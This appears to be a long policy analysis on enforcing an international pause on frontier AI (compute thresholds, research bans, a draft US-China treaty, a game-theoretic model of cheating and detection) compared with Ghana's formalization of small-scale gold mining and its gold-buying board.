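Anthropic prefers to combine measures of a model's final capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work on new systems AI does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the last of these, along with figures on how well staff oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute. A developer would find it harder to manipulate several measures at once than a single one. But a rule that combines more measures leaves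 more room to argue about whether a company has broken it.

### Restricting research

The third remedy is to slow the drift at its source by banning research that makes AI more capable. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restriction of this kind. Governments would have to decide which research to forbid and find out whether anyone was still doing it.

Scher examines the second problem and lists 28 possible measures. Eight target secret projects, 12 apply to organisations that declare themselves to inspectors, five check what declared chips are doing, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some are already used in other fields. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. American nuclear regulators have kept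 resident inspectors at every power plant since 1978.

For declared organisations, Scher favours software that reads their code and flags forbidden experiments without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. The inspectors would need to know that the software had checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They could also review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might invent a better method on a few chips, but it would need a large cluster to get the full benefit, and inspectors could recognise the new method there.

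The main weakness of a limit on AI capability is that much AI research needs very little hardware. According to an analysis Scher cites, developers worked out about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less than the equivalent of eight H100 chips. Eight H100s is more than an ordinary consumer owns, but Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size.

Inspectors would have a better chance of keeping track of the researchers. Scher considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of how many matter, though the number could be a few thousand or many millions depending on who is counted. Interviews and whistleblowers could reveal a good deal about a group of that size. They would reveal much less once AI systems could do the research, because a secret project would then need only chips and a copy of a capable model. Scher suggests preventing anyone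 from building such models, for instance by limiting code to 5% of the training data and setting a maximum score on tests of AI research. The maximum score has the same weakness as every capability test, and the limit on code would also make models worse at ordinary programming.

Research restrictions have another drawback that chip controls mostly avoid. Inspectors would read researchers' code, question them and perhaps monitor their devices. Scher acknowledges that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

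### Would progress keep its pace?

The drift calculations assume that research continues as before, but a moratorium could slow it even without banning it. Researchers need compute to test ideas, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Some important methods bring most of their benefit at large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method saves 10% in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. If many methods are like this, researchers who cannot do large runs will miss some of them, and those they find will do less for models below the threshold. A low threshold might then drift more slowly than the sixfold figure suggests.

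In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research compute to the power 0.45. METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but Tadepalli puts AI's share below half because the company also gave its researchers more compute. Tadepalli sees this as a reason to regulate research compute.

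The table applies the formula to a moratorium, starting from sixfold progress a year.

| Research compute | Research labour | Pace of progress | Time until a hundredfold margin is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 100% | 2.6 years |
| One tenth | Unchanged | 35% | 7 years |
| One tenth | One tenth | 10% | 26 years |
| One tenth | Ten times as much, from AI | 126% | 2 years |

The third row matches the upper end of an informal estimate by Scher, who expects a treaty to reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level because criminal penalties would deter most researchers and investors. At 1%, the formula gives more than 250 years, which mostly shows that it is unreliable for such extreme cases. The formula also leaves out states that do not sign the treaty.

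The last row is the most worrying, because a moratorium that lets people use existing models also lets them use those models for research. A threshold without research restrictions might not reduce research compute at all, because companies barred from large training runs would have many idle chips, and small experiments would be one of the few legal ways to improve their products. The 26-year result therefore depends on governments restricting both research and the chips available for it.

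### How governments could lose the option

Barnett lists this drift as one of 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. They fall into four groups: governments lose track of the hardware, compute thresholds stop working, someone trains a dangerous model, or restraint becomes politically impossible. The developments also reinforce each other. For example, if research restrictions fail, methods improve faster, which makes any untracked chips more dangerous.

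Barnett judges four of the 15 reversible, including the political influence of AI companies and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six, such as the spread of untracked chips, would be difficult to reverse, and the other five, including better methods, almost impossible. Governments can buy back or seize chips, but they cannot make researchers forget a published method, just as Ghana could not make the people in its workshops forget how to build chanfangs.

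Barnett finds no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or which test result would show that a model can automate AI research, so governments might recognise the point only after passing it. *The Closing Window* therefore recommends acting early, by registering existing chips, limiting sales to small buyers and making companies report what their models can do. These steps cost little compared with a halt, so a government would lose little by taking them too soon. This is a weaker argument for starting the moratorium itself early, because as soon as a halt begins, it is expensive and its threshold starts to drift.

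## Enforcing a pause between rival states

A national ban on frontier AI leaves foreign developers free to continue, so a lasting moratorium would need an agreement at least between the United States and China. Each country would have to detect secret work by the other early enough to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates that growing computing power would shorten the time available for this. With Gan's assumed inputs, the two countries would stop finding a pause worthwhile after about 19 months. In late 2026 their governments were discussing AI incidents and military uses of AI but had not agreed to limit development.

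The comparison with mining fails for a pause between rival states. Brazil did not need Venezuela's consent to protect Yanomami land, because a mine in Venezuela does not clear forest in Brazil. A dangerous AI system could do harm everywhere, no matter where its developers built it.

### The draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025) drafted such an agreement in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and believe that superintelligence built with current methods could cause human extinction. Under their draft, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and a technical body would coordinate inspections.

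Each member state would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents on its territory and bring it into a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Large data centres could stay in place under inspection. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site, but they could keep using them remotely. Members would update their chip registers every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

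Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the treaty's limit of 10^24 would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors and cameras would check that other chips were running only permitted work. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch it off.

Members could also request challenge inspections. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. This is a serious weakness because those two countries are the best able to cheat. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and by forbidding members to hide sites from satellites.

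Members would not sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the treaty, which would give those states a reason to join. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, unless the members decided to stop that too. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which international inspectors visit Taiwan's nuclear facilities, although Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

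A member accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The Council could then demand extra monitoring, make the member give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against another member or an outsider, including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The other members would promise not to retaliate. A state could act without the Council's permission, avoiding a veto, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. China or the United States would be much less likely to accept an attack on its data centres as legitimate.

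### How the treaty could fail

Scher and colleagues acknowledge a number of ways in which the treaty could fail.

| Problem | Why it could happen | Remedy in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| A member runs a secret project | It could sabotage the search for chips on its own territory, and clusters of fewer than 100 chips are hard to find | Foreign intelligence, and asylum for whistleblowers |
| A state outside the treaty catches up | It may already have chips, or smuggle them | Embargoes, sanctions and force |
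| Training methods improve | Progress can jump: the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress | A ban on research that makes AI more capable |
| Someone invents a kind of AI that needs few chips | The treaty mostly relies on controlling chips | Wider research bans and an updated treaty |
| A member leaves and races ahead | Chips would still exist, so it could start quickly | A year's notice and the surrender of its large clusters |
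| Existing models can automate AI research | The treaty lets people keep using them | Restrictions on how people use models, as well as on training |

Existing models may already be able to speed up the creation of superintelligence substantially. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the models of the time were not obviously capable of this. Just over a year later, METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI. Inspectors would therefore have to check what companies use their existing models for, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder than detecting the training of a new one.

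They also expect that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a rival's secret project against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves. That choice depends on how quickly a secret project could succeed.

### Six months behind, 12 months to catch up

Gan models a leading country and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up knowledge that the leader has developed. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the follower learns more when it is further behind:

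monthly progress = own research + δ × gap

Here δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes in a month. In a simplified version of the model, the follower's own research adds a constant amount *a* each month. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) ÷ δ

Suppose the gap is 100 points, diffusion closes 13.2% of what remains each month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4 points a month. The follower initially gains 16.6 points a month. At that rate it would catch up in six months, but its gains slow because there is less left to copy as the gap shrinks. After six months, 31 points remain and the follower is gaining only 7.5 a month, so catching up takes 12 months.

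Gan took both the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and calculated how much diffusion would make them consistent. In the full model, which also lets better AI speed up research, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured directly.

### The shrinking response window

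During the pause, neither country makes its AI more capable, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows at half that rate, doubling every year. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more chips and closes the same gap in less time.

The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart (zero in the main example). A detection standard that is fast enough for this window at first can later become too slow. If the follower starts cheating in month 12, it catches up in 8.6 months, so an alarm ten months after the cheating starts comes too late.

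| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monthly chance of detection needed | Will both countries pay for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.1% | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7% | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4% | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.2% | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.5% | No |

The last two columns come from a game in which each country chooses whether to pause or advance. Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If one advances undetected while its rival pauses, it receives 3.2 and the rival receives 0.6. Without monitoring, each country scores higher by advancing whatever the other does, so both advance.

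If monitoring detects one country cheating, the other restarts and both return to a race worth 1.0. If the chance of detection within the response window is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*q* on average. This is no better than the 2.5 from cooperating once *q* reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. The shorter the window, the higher the monthly chance of detection must be to reach 32%.

Each country gains 1.5 points by pausing instead of racing, so it will not give up more than that for monitoring. At the assumed rate, giving up 1.5 points provides a detection chance of about 5.4% a month, which takes 6.9 months to reach a cumulative 32%. The response window falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, a country would have to give up more for enough monitoring than it gains by pausing.

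A 32% chance of detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected 68% of the time. Even at the start of the pause, a 90% chance of catching a secret programme would require about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

### How the result changes

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
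|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Cooperation never starts |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
| The follower has as many chips as the leader but is still six months behind, with no diffusion | Cooperation never starts |

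Matched safety research makes the pause less dangerous, which gives both countries more to lose if it ends. In the half-cost case, the model no longer applies after month 31.8, because a secret programme started later could not catch up before the pause ends as planned at month 36 and the leader resumes. Cooperation therefore does not necessarily fail after month 31.8.

Gan chose the inputs behind all these dates for illustration, and no evidence supports the values placed on survival and control. When Gan varied inputs one at a time in a separate test, compute growth and the cost of monitoring moved the date most. A treaty could influence both. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let the Executive Council cap yearly chip production, and monitoring could become cheaper if trials succeed for equipment like that in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*,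 which would rerun declared work. But the model counts only the resources that monitoring uses. It leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might learn, and exposing these could be the greater loss for both governments.

The result also depends on Gan's assumption that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader, even temporarily. In the model, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause does overtake the leader, but it then has nobody to copy, and the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

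The game also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race, while the scenario behind it puts the chance at 80%. A leader who believed the higher figure would rather let a cheating rival win than restart the race, so the threat to restart would not deter anyone. After some months of safety research, a race becomes less dangerous and the threat more believable. With the scenario's risks, cooperation holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

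Even when cooperation is possible in the model, it may not happen, because racing is still each country's best choice if it expects the other to race.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call. Later that week he met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to remain "under human control".

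The two leaders did agree to keep talking. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" was due to meet by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) says they agreed to create a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, but Mills says they agreed only to discuss one.

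Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one guardrail is that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent also wants American developers to keep their lead, and that the two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

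Xi's call for human control is compatible with almost any policy, including a faster race. Chinese state media's complaint about containment has some basis, because a pause would freeze China in second place. This may matter because, in Gan's model, the more the leader expects to win in a race, the less the follower gains from pausing and the more it gains from cheating.

Scher and colleagues describe a gradual route to their treaty that begins with joint declarations on the use of AI and secure lines of communication. The 2026 talks have produced roughly these first steps. Limits on training come much later on that route, and neither president has publicly offered the inspections that would make them enforceable.

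### How a pause would end

A temporary ban needs a way to end, but past treaties provide little guidance on how to end one. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed agreements on nuclear weapons, warships, biological weapons and the environment. None set out conditions for declaring the goal achieved and ending the treaty. They mostly explain how a country can leave before the goal is met.

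A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may arrive before AI is safe, and developers could spend the last months preparing to resume. Counting AI accidents is also fairly easy. However, a good record with today's models would not prove that stronger ones were safe, and anyone who wanted to prolong the pause could cause accidents deliberately.

Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger but harder to judge. In Finke's example, testers attacked a system for 3,000 hours. Many made it produce harmful output on some of the ten test cases, but none succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first test could have lifted the ban too early.

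Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A member could also leave with four months' notice after an extraordinary event. Four months is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so a member could leave in time to respond if a country outside the treaty started building one.

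The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues has no end date and requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. These terms would protect the remaining members far better if the departing country obeyed them, but a country leaving to build superintelligence would have little reason to do so. Scher and colleagues point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

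Five years is also much longer than cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Members could instead agree to a shorter pause and renew it only if monitoring had improved enough. A nearby end date reduces the temptation to cheat, because a secret programme has less time before its rivals resume. Developers would still have an incentive to prepare for the restart, as Finke warns.

### Pausing alone

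Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Gan's estimate is 12 months, because it accounts for the rival having less to copy once the leader stops. If the leader spent those 12 months on safety research, the global probability of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 80% to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length would lower it to 27%, so the United States could get nearly all of the first-year benefit without China's consent.

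The leader could also extend its lead by guarding its research. Halving diffusion would lengthen the longest safe pause to 15.2 months and lower the risk to 18%. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, roughly the effect export controls aim for, would give a longest safe pause of 13.5 months and a risk of 24%.

The main objection is that a pause at home does not make foreign AI safer. Gan's favourable figures are based on the assumption that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If the follower carries on and its AI remains dangerous, a 12-month pause by the leader lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. Such a pause also uses up the leader's entire lead, so a small error in estimating China's progress could leave the United States behind.

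A poorly designed slowdown could be worse than none. One rule that Gan tests caps the monthly risk from the leader's AI. This mostly slows the final, most dangerous stage of development, so the follower catches up at that stage and the global risk rises from 80% to 97%. The leader also has to use a pause for safety research. If it instead gives all its compute to customers during a 12-month pause, the risk is still 71% and the follower overtakes it.

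These percentages are illustrative, like the rest of the model, but they make a reasonable case for a short American pause devoted to safety, provided that the United States watches China's progress closely. They do not support a long American pause, because a leader pausing alone would lose its lead after 12 months. A mutual pause of 36 months lowers the risk to 2.3%, under the same favourable assumption about the first country to finish.

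## Licensing and formalizing gold miners

Formalization brings miners who work outside the law into registration, regulated trade and oversight. In Ghana it has reached far more of the gold trade than of the mining itself. Declared exports of small-scale gold fell by 91% in 2021, while a 3% tax was in force. By 2025, after the government had scrapped the tax and set up a state buyer, they were about 30 times their 2021 level. Most miners still had no licence, and total mining had probably grown.

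### What a licence requires and offers

A miner who joins the legal system has to tell the state who they are and where they dig, pay fees, stay within a plot, follow environmental rules and sell to an approved buyer. In return they get land to mine. A small-scale licence in Ghana covers up to 25 acres (about ten hectares) for five years and is renewable, according to the *2020 Ghana EITI Technical Report on the ASM Sector* (2023) from GHEITI, the Ghanaian branch of an international transparency initiative for oil, gas and mining.

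A licence should also make it easier to borrow. The Media Foundation for West Africa (2025), a non-profit in Accra, reports that gold buyers usually finance a mine in advance and expect repayment in gold. Hilson and Maconachie argue that miners without title come under the control of such middlemen and of local chiefs. Five years of secure access to land would at least give a miner something to show another lender.

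In Ghana, miners have gained little from the two benefits that should most attract them to licensing, legal sale and protection from raids. The state bought gold from unlicensed miners for decades, so nobody needed a licence to sell. The 2017 ban then stopped licensed mines along with illegal ones.

### Getting a licence in Ghana

Only Ghanaian citizens aged 18 or over may apply, and they must register with the district office of the Minerals Commission. The table combines the steps listed by the Media Foundation for West Africa with the official time limits in the Minerals Commission's *Licence Acquisition Procedure*.

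| Step | Office | Official time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Application for a plot that nobody else holds | Minerals Commission, district office | 5 days to review, 5 to report errors |
| Technical review | Minerals Commission, mineral titles department | 10 days to receive the file, 10 to review it |
| Notice to chiefs and the public | Mineral titles department and district office | 15 days to publish, 10 to complete the file |
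| Environmental permit | Environmental Protection Authority | – |
| Decision | Lands minister | – |
| Notice of the decision, payment and acceptance | Minerals Commission and applicant | 21 days for the notice, 60 to pay |
| Signed licence, then registration | Lands minister, Lands Commission, High Court registry | 30 days to issue |
| Water and operating permits | Water Resources Commission, chief inspector of mines | – |

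The listed time limits add up to 166 days, not counting the minister's decision and three permits. Frank Pedro Asare, who runs the mineral titles department, says a licence typically takes up to 150 days, according to Adom Online's *Minerals Commission receives 50 small-scale mining applications daily*. An online system has cut the commission's own work from about three months to three weeks, GHEITI reports. But the minister still has to sign, and in 2023 thousands of applications and renewals were waiting for that signature, with no official explanation.

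The fees are also high for a poor applicant. According to Hilson and Maconachie, an applicant in the early 2010s paid about $512 for a site plan, $51 for the form, $128 for processing, a $282 "consideration" fee and $384 for the environmental assessment, a total of $1,357 before stamp duty, court fees and land registration. The environmental agency later raised its processing fee to $3,500, which would bring the total to about $4,470, or three and a half ounces of gold at the 2017 price. A crew with an excavator could earn that back fairly quickly, but a labourer on $4 a day, the figure used earlier, would need about three years' pay to cover it.

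### How many miners have one

Estimates usually put the licensed share of small-scale miners at 15% to 30%. The Media Foundation for West Africa cites estimates that 70% to 85% work illegally. *Policies and Legal Challenges in Small-Scale Gold Mining in Ghana* (Kokofu 2021), a doctoral thesis based on 485 respondents in seven mining districts, puts the formalized share of the industry at about 20%.

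The official register suggests a lower figure. The Minerals Commission gave GHEITI a list of all 109 active small-scale licences in 2022. If each licensed mine employed 100 people, their workers would make up about 1.5% of the 730,000 people in small-scale gold mining. To reach even 15%, each mine would have to employ about 1,000 people on ten hectares.

The list may be incomplete, because the government awarded some 900 licences around the end of the ban, and five-year licences from 2018 should still have been valid in 2022. But even 900 mines with 100 workers each would cover only 12% of miners. The true share is therefore probably closer to 15% than 30%, and it could be much lower.

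Few miners have a licence, although many apply. Asare says the commission receives about 50 applications a day, or some 12,500 in a year of 250 working days. Cost and delay must explain much of the gap between applications and licences. Applicants also have to choose a plot without knowing whether it contains gold, because successive governments have not paid for geological surveys of the areas open to small miners. Kokofu's respondents described the process as tedious and reported favouritism, nepotism and corrupt officers.

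Some licensed miners still mine illegally. Isaac Tandoh of the Minerals Commission complained in April 2025 that holders start digging as soon as the licence arrives, without the environmental, water and operating permits they also need (Graphic Online, *Three-step clearance now required before mining*). Someone who has waited five months for a licence, possibly with a hired excavator standing idle, has a reason to start without the other permits.

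### The state as a gold buyer

The gold trade is easier to formalize than the mines, because a state can buy gold without inspecting the mines. Ghana legalized small-scale gold mining in 1989 and licensed buyers at the same time. Over the following years, its state buying agency offered miners better prices and opened an office in Tarkwa, a centre of small-scale mining. The government also let a private company, Miramex, compete with the agency. Declared small-scale output rose from 17,234 ounces in 1990 to 145,662 in 2000, according to Hilson and Maconachie.

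Some of that gold would previously have gone to smugglers, but probably not most of it. GHEITI cites a 1988 World Bank study that put annual losses from smuggling and other irregularities at up to $10 million. If that was the value of the gold, it was at most about 23,000 ounces at the price of the time. Declared output rose by 128,000 ounces, so people must also have been digging more.

The number of miners also grew. World Bank officials had estimated about 30,000 in the early 1990s, and by the following decade estimates ranged from 200,000 to 500,000. The buying programme was one possible cause. Another was that large mines were switching from underground work to mechanized surface mining and laying off workers who knew no other trade. A reliable buyer who didn't ask about licences must have made it easier for those workers to start mining on their own.

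### What a 3% tax did

The government later introduced a 3% withholding tax on small-scale gold. Declared exports then fell sharply, from 39.3 tonnes in 2020 to 3.4 tonnes in 2021, according to figures that Sammy Gyamfi, who now heads the state buying agency, gave to a radio programme, Citi Newsroom reports. Gyamfi dates the tax to 2021, but Graphic Online dates it to 2019. If the earlier date is right, the tax had little effect in its first two years, perhaps because officials were slow to enforce it.

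Ken Ofori-Atta, then finance minister, blamed smuggling for the collapse and halved the tax to 1.5% in the 2022 budget, according to 3News. Recorded output then rose by 550% in a year, according to the lands minister's figures in NorvanReports' *Reduction in withholding tax on unprocessed gold by small-scale miners*. The government abolished the tax in March 2025.

Such a small tax had such a large effect because traders can switch between legal and illegal routes very easily. The tax legally fell on the miner, and the buyer was supposed to deduct it, but the revenue authority could not trace most miners, so it collected the money from exporters. Suppose an exporter caught smuggling loses the gold but faces no other penalty. Paying a 3% tax leaves the exporter with 97% of the gold's value, so smuggling is more profitable whenever the chance of getting caught is below 3%. At a tax rate of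 1.5%, the chance has to be below 1.5%. If border officials caught 2% of smuggled gold, the higher rate would make smuggling worthwhile for almost everyone and the lower rate for almost nobody. Transport costs and bribes complicate this calculation, but traders can still switch routes very easily.

The miners seem to have kept digging throughout. Economists at the University of Ghana, whose report MyJoyOnline summarizes, conclude that production continued in 2021 while the gold left the country by other routes. Trade records support this conclusion. According to Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, Swissaid calculated that Ghana's gold exports to the United Arab Emirates in 2021 were ten times the declared amount. Swissaid also found a gap of 229 tonnes between the exports Ghana declared and the imports other countries recorded from 2019 to 2023. Much of the gold went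 through Togo to Dubai (Adombila and Bruce, 2025, *Ghana lost $11 billion to gold smuggling, links to UAE, report finds*).

The table shows how much the declared figures changed. Some are for exports and others for output, but the difference matters little because the Minerals Commission measures small-scale output by small-scale exports. The 2022 figure was calculated by applying the 550% increase to the 3.4 tonnes of 2021. The last row comes from B&FT's *GoldBod generates US$11.6bn in gold exports* (2026).

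| Year | Declared small-scale gold (tonnes) | Withholding tax |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | About 50 (3News) | 3%, or none yet |
| 2020 | 39.3 (Citi Newsroom) | 3%, or none yet |
| 2021 | 3.4 (Citi Newsroom) | 3% |
| 2022 | About 22 (NorvanReports) | 1.5% |
| 2023 | About 34 (Adombila and Bruce) | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 63.6 (MyJoyOnline) | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 103 (MyJoyOnline) | None from March |
| 2026, to 20 October | 85.4 (B&FT) | None |

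### The Gold Board

In 2025 the government created the Ghana Gold Board, or GoldBod, and gave it the exclusive right to buy, sell and export small-scale gold. From January 2025 to May 2026 the government bought 135.8 tonnes for about $16.1 billion, or about eight tonnes a month, according to Ghanaian Times' *135.843 metric tonnes of gold purchased under GoldBod programme in 17 months* (2026). The finance minister had promised enough money to buy three tonnes a week, or about 13 a month, according to 3News.

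In *The GoldBod did not create gold that did not exist* (2026), Gyamfi describes the rise in gold exports between 2024 and 2025 as a "production clawback" from smugglers. The University of Ghana economists agree that less smuggling explains most of the increase, though they wrote their report for presentation to the GoldBod.

This seems to be only part of the explanation, judging by Swissaid's figures. Swissaid estimated that 34 tonnes of gold went undeclared in 2023, about as much as Ghana recorded from small-scale miners that year, for a total of roughly 68 tonnes. In 2025 the official channels alone handled 103 tonnes, about 50% more. Either smuggling in 2023 was much larger than Swissaid estimated, or traders were bringing in gold from neighbouring countries, or miners were digging much more.

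All three are possible. Travellers who carry gold into Dubai by hand do not have to declare it, so import records could miss a lot of it. But the gold price also rose steeply between 2023 and 2025, which very likely encouraged more digging. The board's prompt cash payments would have encouraged it too.

The board has had more trouble in 2026. By August, licensed buyers had been waiting up to three weeks for their money and some had stopped buying, industry sources told Reuters (*Ghana's GoldBod buyers hit by funding delays, sources say*, 2026). Since June, buyers have also been barred from paying more than the board's published price, apart from small additions such as a bonus for licensed miners. allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reports that the board wants more discipline in the market. The bonus gives miners a reason to get a licence, but the ceiling stops legal buyers from matching smugglers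 who offer more.

The board bought only 5.7 tonnes in October, according to The Herald Ghana's *Ghana refines nearly 95% of GoldBod's October gold purchases locally* (2026). It had averaged up to nine tonnes a month in the first half of the year. Raids on illegal mines may have reduced the supply, or the gold may be going abroad again. The purchase figures don't show which, and what happened in 2021 is a reason not to assume that gold missing from the official count is still in the ground.

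### Buying gold without knowing its origin

The board knows how much gold it buys but often doesn't know where it was mined. GHEITI found in 2023 that officials could not link a significant part of small-scale exports to any licence, which it considered an opportunity for money laundering. The board had been buying gold for more than a year by October 2026, when it was still choosing a contractor for a system to trace gold from mine to export, according to *Sammy Gyamfi outlines plan to track Ghana’s gold from source to export* (2026).

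The Reporters' Collective's *Destination India* accuses the Ghanaian government of laundering illegal gold. Ghana's gold board, GoldBod, denies supporting illegal mining. *GoldBod Cites Land Reclamation and Traceability Investments to Reject Illegal Mining Allegations* (2026) mentions the board's spending on tracing gold, water treatment plants and restoring 50 hectares of the Tano Nimiri Forest Reserve. That area is small compared with the about 15,000 hectares that small-scale miners added to the mined area of southern Ghana in the three years to early 2019.

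If 15% to 30% of miners are licensed and they produce about as much per head as the others, most of the board's gold comes from illegal mines. Licensed miners might produce more, since they are more likely to have machinery. But the board could hardly have bought 100 tonnes in a year if it had refused all unlicensed gold. A strict rule would send that gold back to Togo and Dubai. The government chose a lax rule, which gives illegal miners a safe buyer and has earned the government a great deal of foreign currency.

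### Do licensed miners dig more carefully?

Satellite surveys cannot show whether licensed miners do less damage, because they record pits but not whether the miners have permits. In theory, licensed miners should be more careful because they have a plot to lose and inspectors know where to find them, but this depends on inspectors visiting. Hilson and Maconachie describe the environmental assessment as little more than a checklist, after which the environmental agency plays no part in monitoring the mine. Kokofu found that regulators had too little money and too few staff to supervise miners effectively.

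Tax records suggest that the state stops tracking miners soon after licensing them. Of the 109 licensed operations in 2022, GHEITI found only nine listed as active taxpayers in the revenue authority's system, and none had paid royalties. The Minerals Commission has no duty to share its list with the tax office. A regulator that does not know whether a licensed mine pays tax is also unlikely to know whether the mine has dug beyond its boundary.

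A licence can also hide who is really running a mine. Ghana reserves small-scale mining for Ghanaians, but miners' associations told GHEITI that foreigners, mostly Chinese, were running mines. The Minerals Commission confirmed some of their claims. Most small-scale operators are sole proprietors, who do not have to disclose who really owns the business. The Minerals Commission vets applicants without help from the agencies that investigate financial crime.

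Wealthy Ghanaians can use the licences too. The Media Foundation for West Africa cites two researchers who argue that much "small-scale" mining is now a mechanized, medium-sized industry, whose owners hold adjoining plots that together stretch for kilometres. Each plot may be within the legal limit even though the whole mine exceeds it. An AI developer could similarly split a large training run into several that each fall below a threshold.

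There is less evidence on how often politicians influence who gets a licence. Kokofu's finding of favouritism is general, and the best-documented case is the July 2026 conviction of a regional party chairman for unlawfully assigning mineral rights. But when a minister must sign every licence and does not have to explain delays, applicants with political friends have an advantage.

Licensing also opened some protected land to miners. Under regulations issued in 2022, known as L.I. 2462, a company that already had mineral rights, environmental approval and a water permit could mine in a forest reserve once the Forestry Commission gave it a further permit. A former ruling-party official had run the commission under the same government. Miners cut down the same trees with or without the permit, and a legal mine is harder for soldiers or residents to stop.

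### A legal mining zone in Peru

Peru designated a corridor in Madre de Dios for legal mining, and most of La Pampa's miners moved there after the 2019 raids. The corridor probably helped the raids succeed, because miners with a legal alternative had less reason to resist or return. But a legal zone does not by itself limit the damage inside it. The legal areas lost 25 to 42 hectares of forest a month, more than La Pampa did after the raids.

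### How formal support can help mining grow

Ghana's experience points to a similar limit. Good prices, quick payment and low taxes can make an activity visible to the state within a year or two, much faster than soldiers have managed to suppress it. But recording gold sales does not reduce the amount people dig. A state would face the same problem with AI if it licensed developers and recorded their training runs without limiting those runs.

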